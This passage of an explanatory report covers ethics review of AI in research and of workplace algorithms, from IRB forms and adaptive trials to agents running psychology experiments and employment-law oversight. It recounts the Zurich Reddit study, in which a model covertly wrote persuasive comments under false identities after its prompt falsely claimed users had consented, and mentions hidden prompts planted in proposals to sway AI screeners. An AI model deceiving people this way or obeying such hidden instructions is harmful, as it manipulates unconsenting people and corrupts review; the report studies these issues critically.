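The conditions have applied since 2 August 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*, their extension to AI in certain regulated products took effect the same day. The duties for finished employment systems begin in December 2027. Until then, a vendor needs consent to test a prototype on applicants but could avoid these conditions by putting the tool on the market. Data protection law would still apply.

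The European Commission's non-binding *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) make researchers responsible for whatever the software helps them produce. Researchers should disclose substantial uses, such as interpreting data, and generally should not give other people's personal data to an outside AI service without consent and a clear purpose. *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards*, from the newsletter techinhsr (2026), points out that the guidelines address researchers, their institutions and funders, but not ethics committees. The guidelines describe responsible conduct but do not explain how a committee can check whether a particular researcher will follow it.

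### From the form to the board meeting

In September 2025, Northeastern University in Boston started piloting a form for any study that uses AI, from transcribing interviews to treating people with a chatbot. According to the university's *New Form* (2025), researchers have to explain risks such as bias and hallucination (false statements that the software presents as fact), and how they will tell participants about the AI. The form is meant to give the ethics board the right information at the start, and does not change the standards for approval.

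The University of Michigan added questions about AI to its main application in May 2026. Researchers who use AI only to draft documents or write up meeting notes need only say so. Others must identify the tool and its provider. Under the university's guidance, *AI Use in Human Research Studies*, they should also describe the tool's input and output data, whether the system adapts, and what part its output plays in final decisions.

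In the slides *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research*, Chuan Huang (2026), a radiology researcher who reviews studies for Emory University's board, suggests that an AI problem concerns the board only when it affects participants and could change what the board requires. The slides are not official university policy. Inaccurate software measurements of tumours in old scans are mainly a scientific problem if nobody uses the results in treatment, but a chatbot that gives a participant invented advice about a cancer diagnosis is a safety problem. Huang would usually bring in an AI expert when participants talk to an unscripted chatbot or when software influences their treatment or eligibility, and the insomnia study involves both.

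The MRCT Center sets out the review as a series of questions. The board first establishes that the study is research on people, then asks what the AI is for, what is known about it, and whether anyone has analysed its risks. It then checks for exemptions and decides whether the study involves more than minimal risk, meaning more than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations. If it does, the full board must review it. A chatbot that treats distressed, exhausted people without a therapist present probably involves more than minimal risk.

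The MRCT Center deals separately with AI that helps to run a study, for instance by finding participants, and suggests that such AI may fall outside the board's ethical review. Recruitment software seems to need that review, however, because boards have to check that researchers select participants fairly, and they cannot do this without knowing how the software chose whom to invite.

### More scrutiny as the software approaches people

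Many AI projects reach an ethics board long before any participant uses the software. In *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)* (2026), research ethics specialist Tamiko Eto and three co-authors propose a three-stage model that matches the review to the project's progress. The University of Washington already uses an earlier version.

| Stage | In the insomnia study | Usual review at the University of Washington |
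|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The team trains the chatbot on old transcripts | Expedited, without a full board meeting |
| Translation | Therapists grade its replies to test messages, and nobody's care changes | Expedited, generally with advice from an AI expert |
| Deployment | Night-shift staff use it | More likely a full board meeting, generally with advice from an AI expert |

At the University of Washington, the ethics board reviews one stage of a system's development at a time, and researchers must apply again or amend their application before starting the next stage. This means the full board doesn't have to debate a prototype that may never work, and researchers can't use approval to analyse records as approval to treat people.

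Reviewing a system in stages has two weaknesses. Developers choose the training data in the first stage, when scrutiny is lightest, and bias in that data can be hard to remove later. The stages also overlap if a chatbot keeps learning from participants' messages, because the researchers are developing the software and using it on people at the same time. A board would be wise to treat such a study as deployment from the first day.

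### What the board looks for

Researchers should use the consent form to tell participants what the software does and whether a person checks its output before it affects them. The University of Washington also wants participants to be told whether the system adapts and whether anyone will reuse or sell their data. If a nurse leaves the study after the team has trained a model on her messages, the researchers can delete the messages but may be unable to remove their influence from the model. Huang advises researchers to explain this limit in advance and not to promise retraining unless it is feasible. UMass Lowell similarly advises researchers not to promise that an outside company will delete data if they cannot verify it.

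To check for bias, the board needs separate results for each group. Suppose that the chatbot recognises 99% of urgent messages from native English speakers but only 60% of those from other participants, who write a tenth of the urgent messages. Its overall success rate would be about 95%, and a form that gave only that figure would hide the difference. In a hospital, cleaners may be much more likely than doctors to be in the group with the lower rate.

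Researchers have to state in the oversight plan who reads the chatbot's riskier exchanges and how soon. Night-shift workers will often write in the early hours. If a therapist starts reading flagged messages at 9 a.m., a participant who mentions suicide at 3 a.m. waits six hours for a human reply. UMass Lowell asks how soon a qualified person will respond, and asks for a way to get help that does not depend on the software. The MRCT Center, Michigan and UMass Lowell ask researchers to describe human oversight, but not to show how many mistakes the overseers catch. A board could ask for that too, and a researcher could measure it by planting urgent messages in a trial run before anyone enrols.

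Approval is of little use if the software then changes. The vendor might replace the chatbot's underlying model halfway through the study, so that the first 100 participants and the last 100 receive different treatments. UMass Lowell suggests keeping the same version for the whole study and pausing enrolment if a material change is unavoidable. At the University of Michigan, researchers need the board's approval before they change how a study uses AI. The Common Rule makes an exception for removing an immediate hazard, so researchers could switch off a dangerous chatbot first and inform the board afterwards.

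Researchers set stopping rules before a study begins to define what will halt it. The insomnia team might agree to pause if any message about suicide goes unanswered for ten minutes, or if 5 of the first 50 participants sleep markedly worse. Researchers who wait to see the results before choosing a limit may find reasons to continue, especially if they built the chatbot.

### When participants work for the hospital

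A ward manager who is enthusiastic about the chatbot may recruit half the ward's nurses without threatening anyone, because they depend on her for shifts and references and may worry that refusing will look uncooperative. The Common Rule requires additional safeguards for participants who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, but it does not list employees as an example, so the board has to recognise the problem itself.

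Anyone who finds out that the worker is taking part also learns that he has insomnia, which the hospital might consider relevant to whether he should handle drugs at night. His messages to the chatbot may mention alcohol, a second job or a quarrel with his supervisor. The University of Washington lists effects on employment among the risks that a consent form may need to describe.

Researchers should reduce the risk as well as describe it. Someone outside the participants' chain of command should recruit them, and managers should not learn who joined, refused or left. The researchers should keep the chatbot's records away from the personnel department and publish no results for small groups. If only four people on a ward take part and the report says that three of them drink to fall asleep, their colleagues may be able to guess who they are.

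In this trial the hospital is the employer and its reputation also benefits from the research. Some members of its ethics board may work there too. An outside board could review the study, or the team could recruit at hospitals where it has no influence. Excluding employees altogether would make little sense, because the treatment is for night-shift workers.

Pressure on staff to take part is harder to remove when researchers test management software itself. If a new algorithm assigns shifts to half of a warehouse's staff, a worker can refuse to let the researchers use her data but may be unable to refuse the shifts. A board should ask whether the employer will let her keep the old system, because without that choice her signed consent form is weak evidence that she agreed freely.

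### A trial that changes the odds

The insomnia software assigns participants by Thompson sampling, a method that sends more people to whichever programme appears better while continuing to try the other. It starts by treating every recovery rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely for each programme (a uniform prior), then updates these probabilities as results arrive.

Suppose 12 of the first 20 participants on A recover, and 8 of the first 20 on B. The recovery rate for A now has a Beta(13, 9) distribution and the rate for B has a Beta(9, 13) distribution, where the first number is recoveries plus one and the second is failures plus one. The average estimates are 59% for A and 41% for B, and the probability that A is better is about 90%.

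For the next participant, the software draws a random recovery rate from each distribution and assigns the programme with the higher draw. Programme A has the higher draw about 90% of the time, so about 18 of the next 20 participants will get A if no new results arrive.

The evidence for A is still weak. If both programmes cured half of the people who used them, one would lead the other by at least four recoveries about 27% of the time. A board therefore has to decide how far the software may act on an early lead. The table shows what happens to the next 100 people if one programme cures 60% of participants and the other 40%.

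| Share assigned to A | Recoveries if A is the better programme | Recoveries if B is the better programme | Evenly split participants who would give equally precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 75% | 55 | 45 | 75 |
| 90% | 58 | 42 | 36 |

If programme A is better, assigning 90% of the 100 participants to it would produce eight more recoveries than an even split. But with only ten people on B, the trial would measure the difference between the programmes only as precisely as an evenly split trial of 36 people. Capping A's share at 75% would produce three fewer recoveries than the 90% split but about twice as much information. The cap seems worthwhile if thousands of shift workers will later use whichever programme does better in the trial, but less so if the condition is rare and most of the people who have it are in the trial.

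Shifting the odds of assignment can also make one programme look better when the two are equally good. Suppose that 50% of participants recover in winter and 70% in summer, when the wards are quieter, whichever programme they are on. The software assigns 50 of the 100 winter participants and 90 of the 100 summer participants to A, and the rest to B. By autumn, 88 of the 140 people on A have recovered (63%), compared with 32 of the 60 on B (53%). The researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing people who enrolled in the same season, and the board should check that they plan to.

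Repeated checks cause a similar problem. If researchers test for a winner at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as a conventional 5% test finds one, the chance of declaring a false winner rises from 5% to about 14%. They need to set a stricter limit for each check before the trial begins. It would also help if an independent committee saw the running results, because staff who notice that nearly everyone is getting programme A will guess that it is ahead and might delay enrolling a friend until the friend is more likely to get it.

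Defenders of adaptive trials can fairly argue that an ordinary trial would keep assigning half of the participants to a treatment that is probably worse. Whether an adaptive trial is acceptable depends on consent as well as statistics. Participants should know that their chance of getting each treatment will change, and that the software may favour a treatment whose early results were better only by chance.

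The board approves the method for changing the odds and the limits on them, such as even assignment for the first 40 people and a cap of 75% after that. It does not have to approve each participant's odds separately, but the researchers need new approval if they later want to raise the cap.

### Questions for the researchers

These questions are more revealing than a description of the software, because a weak answer to any of them is easy to recognise. Even a complete description can fail to show that the plan is bad.

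| What the board should ask | An answer that should worry it |
|---|---|
| Which decisions about participants will the software make or influence? | "It only supports the team" |
| Which version will they use, and who can change it? | The vendor updates it without notice |
| Where do participants' data go? | To a company whose storage rules nobody has read |
| How well does it work for each group in the study? | A single figure for overall accuracy |
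| Who checks its output, how soon, and how many planted mistakes did they catch? | A named doctor, with no deadline and no test |
| How can someone undo a wrong output? | The participant can complain |
| What will a participant's manager learn? | Attendance, "for scheduling purposes" |
| What can the team delete if someone leaves? | "Everything", although it is training a model |
| How far can the odds of each treatment shift? | As far as the algorithm takes them |
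| What will stop the study, and who decides? | The researchers will use their judgement |

### Do boards catch the problems?

There is little direct evidence on how well boards review AI studies. The most specific figure is in *AI HSR Risk Reference Tool*, a guide for board members, where Eto reports that the tool increased reviewers' confidence by 21% in tests at more than 23 institutions. Eto developed the tool, and greater confidence does not necessarily mean better reviews. In the techinhsr newsletter, Eto also describes a significant gap in boards' capacity and knowledge of AI. Eto has an interest in pointing out this gap because he or she promotes a method for closing it, but universities' recent rush to issue forms and guidance suggests that boards see the gap too.

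Evidence about boards in general is not much better. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, invented a company and a risky surgical gel, then sent a plan for a study of the gel to three boards. Two rejected it and one approved it. Employers can test their own reviewers with planted errors in the same way. Three boards are far too few to estimate how often boards would approve such a study, and in 2023 the GAO was still recommending that federal agencies work out how to measure whether boards protect participants.

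Ethics boards cannot foresee every harm, but they can help protect participants by requiring comparison groups and regular safety checks. The board that approved the trial of kidney alerts had no obvious reason to expect the extra deaths that the comparison group revealed at two hospitals. Boards also vary in their power. A committee at the University of Zurich, for example, could only advise the researchers who later tested AI-written arguments on unsuspecting Reddit users.

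### Boards that use AI themselves

Boards receive more applications than they can easily handle, and some researchers think language models could help. *EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) discusses a proposal by Porsdam Mann and colleagues to train a model on a board's past decisions and give it access to the institution's policies. In small trials, general-purpose models have applied basic ethical standards to study plans and flagged possible problems.

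Grohmann, who heads a research ethics committee in Austria, objects to automating any part of the decision. Models produce made-up information and can give different verdicts on the same application on different days. A model trained on a board's past decisions may also reproduce its prejudices, for instance against studies based on interviews. And if a mistake leads to serious harm, it may be unclear who is responsible. Grohmann concedes that human reviewers are also inconsistent, so inconsistency alone is not enough reason to reject automation. A more serious danger is that board members will stop thinking for themselves, because the experiments on hiring and fact-checking showed how readily people can adopt a suggestion they have seen.

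Grohmann's own tool, EthicAlly, helps applicants instead. A social scientist submits a study plan, and within about a minute a language model returns a report on matters such as consent and confidentiality, with a risk score from 1 to 5. The researcher can fix problems before applying to the board, which still makes the decision. The tool is a prototype, and its risk score could falsely reassure researchers. But it may be particularly useful in Austria, where the law does not require ethics review for social science and some researchers have no committee to consult.

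A board could safely use software for narrower jobs, such as checking whether an application includes a stopping rule or whether the consent form and the study plan describe the same data. Members can verify those answers in seconds. For the ethical judgement, they could write down their own concerns before reading the software's report. Uploading an unpublished study plan to an outside service may also compromise its confidentiality.

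Applicants may also try to manipulate the software. The European guidelines warn funders that proposals can contain hidden prompts, which are instructions invisible to human readers that may lead an AI system to assess the proposal favourably. Eto advises boards that use AI for screening to adopt a policy against hidden prompts. A policy will not stop applicants who are determined to cheat, so a board should also give the software a plain-text copy of each application, in which a member can see all the text that the software processes.

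## What changes when an AI system runs the study itself?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a recruitment website, so that it can carry out a long task without a person directing each step. Since 2025, researchers have used agents to design psychology experiments, recruit people online, collect their answers and analyse the results. Ordinary ethics review works fairly well when the agent can only choose among harmless options that people have defined beforehand, but it works poorly when the agent writes its own messages to participants, because a board cannot read those messages in advance.

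### The experiment on r/changemyview

In the best-known dispute, AI wrote only the messages, and people ran the rest of the study. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Researchers linked to the University of Zurich joined these debates with comments written by a language model, without telling anyone. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) dates the experiment to between November 2024 and March 2025.

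The researchers later said they had used 13 accounts, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*, while 404 Media reported dozens of bots. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments.

Mein-MMO's *An experiment on Reddit shows how AI can manipulate people* quotes the researchers' draft paper, in which the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as those of human users. This does not prove that the AI argued better, because some of the AI accounts posed as survivors of sexual violence, and a comment on that subject is more persuasive when its author claims to be a survivor.

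The university's ethics committee had seen a plan in April 2024. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* describes the plan as four studies of whether AI could reduce polarisation in political discussion, one of which would use chatbots in online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and asked for a better justification. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the committee also recommended informing participants as much as possible and following Reddit's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers followed neither recommendation.

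According to the forum's moderators, the researchers also switched from the general, values-based arguments they had planned to arguments tailored to each person, without asking the committee again. The Decoder reports that this conflicted with the study's preregistration, the plan that researchers file before they collect data. The prompt also falsely told the model that the users had consented. A board therefore cannot count on a model to refuse an unethical study, since whoever writes the prompt can misdescribe the study.

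Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes a note in which the researchers said they had manually reviewed every comment to make sure it was not harmful. Checking the text did not address the main objection, which was that nobody had agreed to take part.

The Zurich researchers argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. In Horizons' *Point of view*, Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst accepts that some studies can go ahead without consent if the risk is low, no other method would answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. She says researchers must then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. She also says research in a community needs the consent of whoever runs that community, but the Zurich team approached the moderators only after the experiment. The team could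 have asked them to announce that some comments over the next few months might come from AI, without saying which. That might have made users more suspicious, but it would have given them a choice about taking part.

The moderators told the forum's 3.8 million users about the study in April 2025, complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The faculty's ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but it judged the risks minimal and considered suppressing the findings disproportionate. After a public outcry, the researchers apologised and decided not to publish, and Reddit made legal demands. The commission now intends to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities beforehand.

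The university also said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that responsibility lay with the researchers. This is hard to reconcile with the formal warning, since universities usually discipline only people they are responsible for.

### Software that runs psychology experiments

*Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that did much more of the work. The paper first circulated as *Virtuous Machines*, and several of the researchers work for Explore Science, the Australian company that owns the software.

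The researchers gave the system two established tests, one of visual memory and one of rotating shapes in the mind, and a questionnaire about how vividly people picture things. More than 50 agents divided up the work of searching the literature, forming hypotheses, calculating how many participants they needed and drafting a recruitment notice for Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Then the agents cleaned the data, wrote the analysis code and drafted a paper. Each study took about 17 hours of computing and cost about $114, plus about $4,500 to pay the participants.

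An Australian ethics committee, Bellberry, had approved the research, and the system could use only the approved tests. People prepared the web page with the consent form. The software could have opened the study by itself, but the researchers checked the settings and launched it by hand. Two experimenters watched for messages from participants throughout. People thus stayed involved wherever a mistake could hurt someone, while errors in most of the software's work could damage only the science.

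Having an AI system run the research damaged the science a little. The system wrote three papers from the same 288 participants, although it had calculated that the third study needed 566. Expert reviewers found false statements about earlier research. One paper was also unclear about a cut-off, which was 70% in the preregistration and 65% in the analysis.

Two systems from 2026 launch studies automatically. One is Auto-Psych. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) used it to study, among other things, which sequences of coin flips look random to people. It picks the sequences for which competing theories' predictions differ most, recruits participants through Prolific, revises the theories and starts the next experiment. Its nine coin-flip experiments had 359 participants. The researchers worked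 under a protocol that Stanford's ethics board had approved. They gave the agents strict templates, and the software added a standard consent form to every experiment.

The other, AutoCog, runs experiments in which people choose between two fictitious products using expert ratings. In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) ran it twice. Each run had ten experiments with 25 people each, and no researcher intervened between experiments. AutoCog produced a new theory that an extra rating point matters less when the ratings are already high, and a separate study with new participants supported it.

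| Step | What software has done | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Formed hypotheses and chose what participants would see | Chose the topic, the task and the limits |
| Recruitment | Opened studies on Prolific and waited for them to fill | Launched the 2025 study by hand |
| Interviews | Questioned job applicants by voice in the Philippine hiring experiment | Decided whom to hire |
| Adapting the questions | Based each new experiment on earlier participants' answers | Wrote the templates |
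| Exclusion | Wrote and applied rules for discarding unreliable data | Read the results afterwards |
| Payment | Recruited people at a fixed rate | Apparently set the rate |
| Analysis | Wrote the code, compared theories and drafted papers | Checked the work and, in 2026, wrote the papers |

Auto-Psych's coin-flip task paid participants about $15 an hour, while AutoCog paid $0.80 for six to eight minutes, or $6 to $8 an hour. Letting an agent decide whom to exclude or refuse to pay would be riskier than letting it choose coin flips, because wrongful rejections can keep people out of other studies. Auto-Psych admitted only people with an approval rate of at least 98% on Prolific, so three wrongful rejections in 100 tasks were enough to exclude someone.

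Other uses are still proposals. Wehr and colleagues want to extend their system to medicine and connect it to laboratory robots. Jagadish and colleagues suggest running early experiments on AI models that imitate human behaviour, and recruiting people only to test the theories that pass. That would save participants' time if the models imitate people well.

AI interviewers adapt more than any of these psychology systems, because each question can depend on the last answer. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Generative AI (GAI)*, the ethics board at NC State University asks researchers to consider whether the software's tone or wording could lead participants towards certain answers. The board also wants participants to know when they are dealing with AI and to have a clear way to ask for a person.

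### Is the named investigator still responsible?

Formally, an ethics board still expects a named person to answer for the study. NC State University lets AI answer participants' factual questions but not obtain their consent by itself. A trained investigator must be present unless the board has waived consent or the study is exempt. Wehr and colleagues accept that identifiable human authors must answer for published work, and want publishers to distinguish real accountability from a mere signature.

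The investigator may know little about the study she is accountable for. The system that Wehr and colleagues built wrote about 7,700 lines of code per study. At five seconds a line, reading them would take almost 11 hours, and the system is meant to save that time. It would be more realistic to expect her to approve the few decisions that affect participants directly, such as whom the agent recruits, what it shows them and when it must stop.

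The Zurich case shows a different weakness, which is that an investigator can leave the institution whose committee reviewed the plan. A committee could make its approval lapse on the day the investigator leaves, so that the study cannot start until another institution takes it on.

### What did the board approve?

Ethics reviewers usually read a study's questions before participants do. With Auto-Psych they could not have read them all, because the software chose later questions based on earlier answers. They could still approve the template and the range of possible questions, which were about sequences of coin flips and unlikely to upset anyone.

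A program checks each proposed experiment against AutoCog's limits, which makes them stricter than a written promise. The agent may vary the experts, their reliability and the ratings, but participants always choose between two products and never make more than 100 choices. NC State University similarly asks applicants to document an AI tool's limits and cut-offs.

Suppose that an agent runs the insomnia trial for night-shift hospital staff. The board could divide possible changes like this:

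| The agent may change without new approval | The team needs new approval for |
|---|---|
| The order of the questions | A new sensitive topic, such as drug use |
| Which questions it picks from an approved list | A new group of participants |
| The time of a reminder, within hours the participant chose | Personal data from outside the study |
| How many people it recruits, up to a maximum | Lower pay, or hiding that it is AI |

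The Zurich researchers' switch to tailored arguments would clearly belong on the right. But no list can cover every sentence a chatbot might write. The board could also read a random sample of messages from a trial run, but the sample would have to be large. If 1% of the messages are unacceptable, a sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of containing at least one, while a sample of 300 has a 95% chance.

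### Who reports a deviation?

Agents can keep better records than people do. AutoCog logs every proposed experiment, result and revision in a form that other software can read, and the system built by Wehr and colleagues logs all its activities. But logging a problem does not alert anyone to it. Experts found the confusion over the 70% and 65% cut-offs by reading the finished paper.

Prystawski and colleagues disclose several problems in footnotes. A mistake in the template kept the coin-flip trials from appearing in random order, and a bug discarded six of eight theories partway through one run. The researchers also loosened a rule for dropping theories after finding that it would have eliminated all but one. None of this put participants at risk, but a single error in a template can easily spread to every experiment that uses it. If researchers write the approved cut-offs and limits in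 a form that software can read, a separate program could compare them with the log each night and email the board about any difference.

That program should not be another agent from the same system. Wehr and colleagues found that their system's own error checks seldom corrected a false premise once it had entered the system's reasoning.

### Who notices distress?

A human interviewer can see that a participant is crying, but software that only waits for Prolific to report a study as complete will miss it. The psychology systems avoided this problem by using dull, harmless tasks. The problem was worse on Reddit, because people who do not know they are in a study have no reason to report distress to a researcher.

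NC State University requires investigators to monitor an AI intervention directly when its risk assessment calls for it. For the insomnia trial, a therapist would need to be on call whenever the chatbot is available. For a survey, it may be enough to let the agent recruit only when somebody is reading messages. Otherwise, it could finish an analysis at 2 a.m. and immediately open the next experiment.

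Automatic halts are useful if they stop recruitment early. Suppose a badly chosen question upsets one participant in five. An agent that admits 40 people at once will upset about eight before anyone can react. If it admits five and waits for someone to read their comments before admitting more, it will upset about one. Waiting adds a few hours, which matters little in most psychology studies.

### Are the existing rules enough?

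Some of the evidence suggests that existing review procedures are adequate. The University of Michigan lists agentic AI among the tools that researchers must describe and asks whether a system runs with limited human oversight, but it handles changes through its standard procedure for amendments. Boards have long approved interviews in which a person follows a list of topics and improvises the follow-up questions. In the Zurich experiment, the committee spotted the problem and gave sensible advice, which the researchers ignored, so AI had not created a gap in the review. Human writers with false identities would have wronged the forum's users in much the same way.

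This argument is largely right about the text of the rules. A new approval system for AI agents would add little to a study of coin flips, and in Zurich a binding decision would have helped more than a special rule about AI. The argument is weaker on supervision, because an investigator can correct only the problems she finds. An agent can stray from the topic list in hundreds of conversations before she checks, whereas a human interviewer does so in one conversation at a time. Boards can use their existing powers to address this by requiring enforced limits, small first groups of participants and a person on call as conditions of approval.

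The existing rules do little about people who have no ethics board. Paying the 250 participants in one AutoCog run cost $200 before the platform's fees, so a private individual could afford ten experiments. Prolific could ask for proof of ethics approval before it lets software open a study. Reddit would be harder to protect, because the Zurich researchers needed only user accounts to run their study there.

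## Who examines systems that manage staff?

Ethics boards seldom review the software that employers use for scheduling or dismissal, because its purpose is to manage people, not to produce generalizable knowledge. A supermarket chain could give half its stores a new rota algorithm, compare sick leave in the two halves after six months and keep the cheaper version without a board's permission. Other people may still examine the software, but few can stop the employer from using it.

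| Procedure | Who carries it out | What they look at | Can they stop the system? | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment (EU and UK) | The employer | Risks to the people whose data it uses | The employer can, and so can a data protection authority | A few enforcement cases |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (EU) | Public bodies and some companies | Risks to the rights of the people affected | Only the organisation itself, at this stage | None yet: it starts in December 2027 |
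| Co-determination (Germany) | The works council, with the employer | Monitoring, selection criteria and each dismissal | Often, until the two sides agree or a committee decides | One experiment on consultation and some individual cases |
| Royal Decree 723/2026 (Spain) | The employer, which informs each employee | Nobody has to examine anything | No | None yet: it started in October 2026 |
| Bias audit (New York City) | An independent auditor | Pass rates by sex and by race or ethnicity | No, whatever the result | Very few published audits |

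### Assessments that employers write themselves

Under the GDPR and its UK version, an employer must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. One of the law's examples is systematic profiling that leads to significant decisions, so most software that scores applicants or recommends dismissals will need an assessment. The employer must describe what it will do with the data, judge whether this is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks and explain how it will reduce them. It must also seek the views of the people affected or their representatives, but only "where appropriate".

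A candid assessment could have revealed the retail chain's problem before any applicant took the personality test. Its author would have had to explain why the test was necessary, what would happen to a good candidate whom the test labelled red, and how one recruiter would find time to read 340 applications.

But the person who writes the assessment usually works for the company that wants the software. If she concludes that a high risk will remain despite the safeguards, the company must consult the data protection authority, which normally has eight weeks to reply and can forbid the processing. She therefore has a reason to rate the remaining risk as medium, because the company can then go ahead without consulting anyone or having to publish the assessment.

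Authorities sometimes intervene. In 2021 Italy's authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million for several breaches, including the lack of an impact assessment. Spain's agency told a company that an AI tool for screening applicants needed risk checks and real human review before use, according to Rijo (2026), in *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms*. Sáenz (2026), in *Qué exige la AEPD antes de usar IA para cribar candidaturas*, reports that the agency also requires verifiable audits.

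In 2020 the data protection authority in Lower Saxony ordered Amazon to stop continuously recording individual workers' output at its warehouse in Winsen, near Hamburg. A court overturned the order in 2023, partly because it accepted that the company needed the data to run the warehouse.

Some harms fall outside these assessments. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, lists several gaps in data protection law, including collective harms and anonymous data (Adams-Prassl, in *Regulating AI at Work*). For example, a warehouse might use anonymous team figures to raise everyone's targets, so that all staff have to work faster even though no individual's data was used.

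California's privacy rules require a similar assessment, with even weaker outside checks. The Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, points out that the employer conducts and approves the assessment itself, and normally has to review it only once every three years. The employer sends the state a yearly summary, but the full report only on request. It must consult the employees who operate the system, but not those whom the system manages. The stated aim is to restrict processing whose risks outweigh its benefits, but the rules set no consequence for an employer that finds such risks and continues anyway. The institute's paper argues for stronger unions, and its criticism of this missing consequence seems fair, since an assessment that cannot lead to a refusal mostly just documents the risks.

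The EU's AI Act also requires some organizations to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, such as equality and privacy. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It leaves out most private employers, although the Act classifies their hiring and management systems as high-risk. A city council that screens its trainees with the retail chain's personality test will have to do the assessment, but the chain will not. The European Parliament had wanted nearly all users of high-risk systems to do one, but negotiators narrowed the duty in the final talks.

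An organisation that has this duty must say whom the system will affect, how long and how often it will use it, what harm is likely, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. It then notifies the national authority of the results, but doesn't have to wait for approval.

### A works council can say no

Employees at a workplace elect a works council to represent them in dealings with management. In Germany, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. The statute refers to technology "designed" for monitoring, but the courts apply it to any technology that can monitor workers. A warehouse's handheld scanners therefore count even if the company bought them to find parcels. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. An employer that goes ahead in the meantime risks a court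 order to stop.

The council also has a role in hiring and dismissal. The employer needs its consent for applicant questionnaires and for staff selection guidelines, including guidelines that AI draws up. Before every dismissal, the employer must tell the council its reasons and hear its response; otherwise the dismissal is void. If the Fresno warehouse had been in Leipzig, a council member who worked near the conveyor could have mentioned the jam before the worker was dismissed, even though a personnel officer might not have thought to ask about it.

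Members of a German works council may not understand a machine-learning model, but since 2021 the law has treated an outside expert as necessary when a council has to assess AI, and the employer normally pays. The larger weakness is that fewer than one in ten eligible private workplaces has a council, though these workplaces are mostly large and employ roughly two in five private-sector workers. Councils in many other countries can ask for information and give an opinion, but cannot block a system.

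There is some evidence that involving workers is also good for the business. Aloisi and De Stefano report that in an OECD experiment in three German firms, consulting workers preserved productivity gains while improving job quality. This matters because employers may fear that consultation will weaken a useful system or make it less profitable. However, three firms is a very small sample, and German managers are used to dealing with employee representatives. Firms that let researchers experiment on them are probably also more open to consultation than most.

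Consultation also seems to have worked at BT Group, the British telecommunications company, which designed an algorithm for assigning jobs to its mobile repair workers with those workers' help. Adams-Prassl reports that the company got the savings and efficiency it hoped for, while the workers could still influence their schedules and respond to unforeseen events. A single success chosen for a policy paper is weak evidence, but the method might work because repair workers know which jobs take longer than the software predicts.

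### Spain's duty to tell each employee

Since 5 October 2026, Spanish employers that use algorithmic or automated systems to make decisions have had to tell employees so in writing. If a system helps decide working hours, tasks, pay, promotion, place of work, dismissal or other conditions, the employer must also explain the system's guidelines, criteria and operating rules. Rijo reports that these requirements, set out in Royal Decree 723/2026, generally cover jobs lasting more than four weeks, including public-sector jobs.

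New employees must receive this information before they start work. Existing employees who lack it can request it, and the employer must reply within 30 working days. If a rule changes, the employer must tell employees by the day the change takes effect. The employer cannot simply refer them to a law or collective agreement, as it can for some other terms of employment.

The duty became stricter while the government was drafting it. The March version, Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social's *Real Decreto por el que se transpone la Directiva (UE) 2019/1152* (2026), would have required employers to disclose that a system existed and which working conditions it affected, but not its rules, and only if it processed personal data. In September, the labour ministry presented access to "algorithmic criteria and rules" as one of the decree's main guarantees (Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social's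 *El Gobierno aprueba blindar el derecho a la información de las condiciones* (2026)).

The difference would matter to a warehouse worker whose employer flags any shift with more than 30 idle minutes. The employer could have told her only that software helps decide on dismissals under the draft. Under the final decree, it should probably tell her about the 30-minute limit and what counts as idle. She could then object that the scanner also counts time lost to a broken conveyor.

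Machine-learning models are harder to explain. An employer could list 200 variables and their weights, which would be accurate but useless to almost everyone. Adams-Prassl supports disclosure to workers but warns against overloading them with information. Workers would probably learn more from a few worked examples, such as how a late arrival changes next month's shifts.

Spain's "rider law" has given works councils a related right since 2021. Employers must tell them the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs (Boletín Oficial del Estado (2021)). Diario Sabemos' *Tu jefe ya no necesita conocerte para decidir sobre ti* (2026) describes the decree as extending this transparency from representatives to individuals. The two rights could reinforce each other, because when a worker notices a strange flag, the council can check whether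 the same rule affects others. But neither right lets anyone veto the software, and the decree does little for rejected applicants, who never become employees.

### New York City's bias audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use certain software to choose among job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also publish the results and notify candidates (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

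The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

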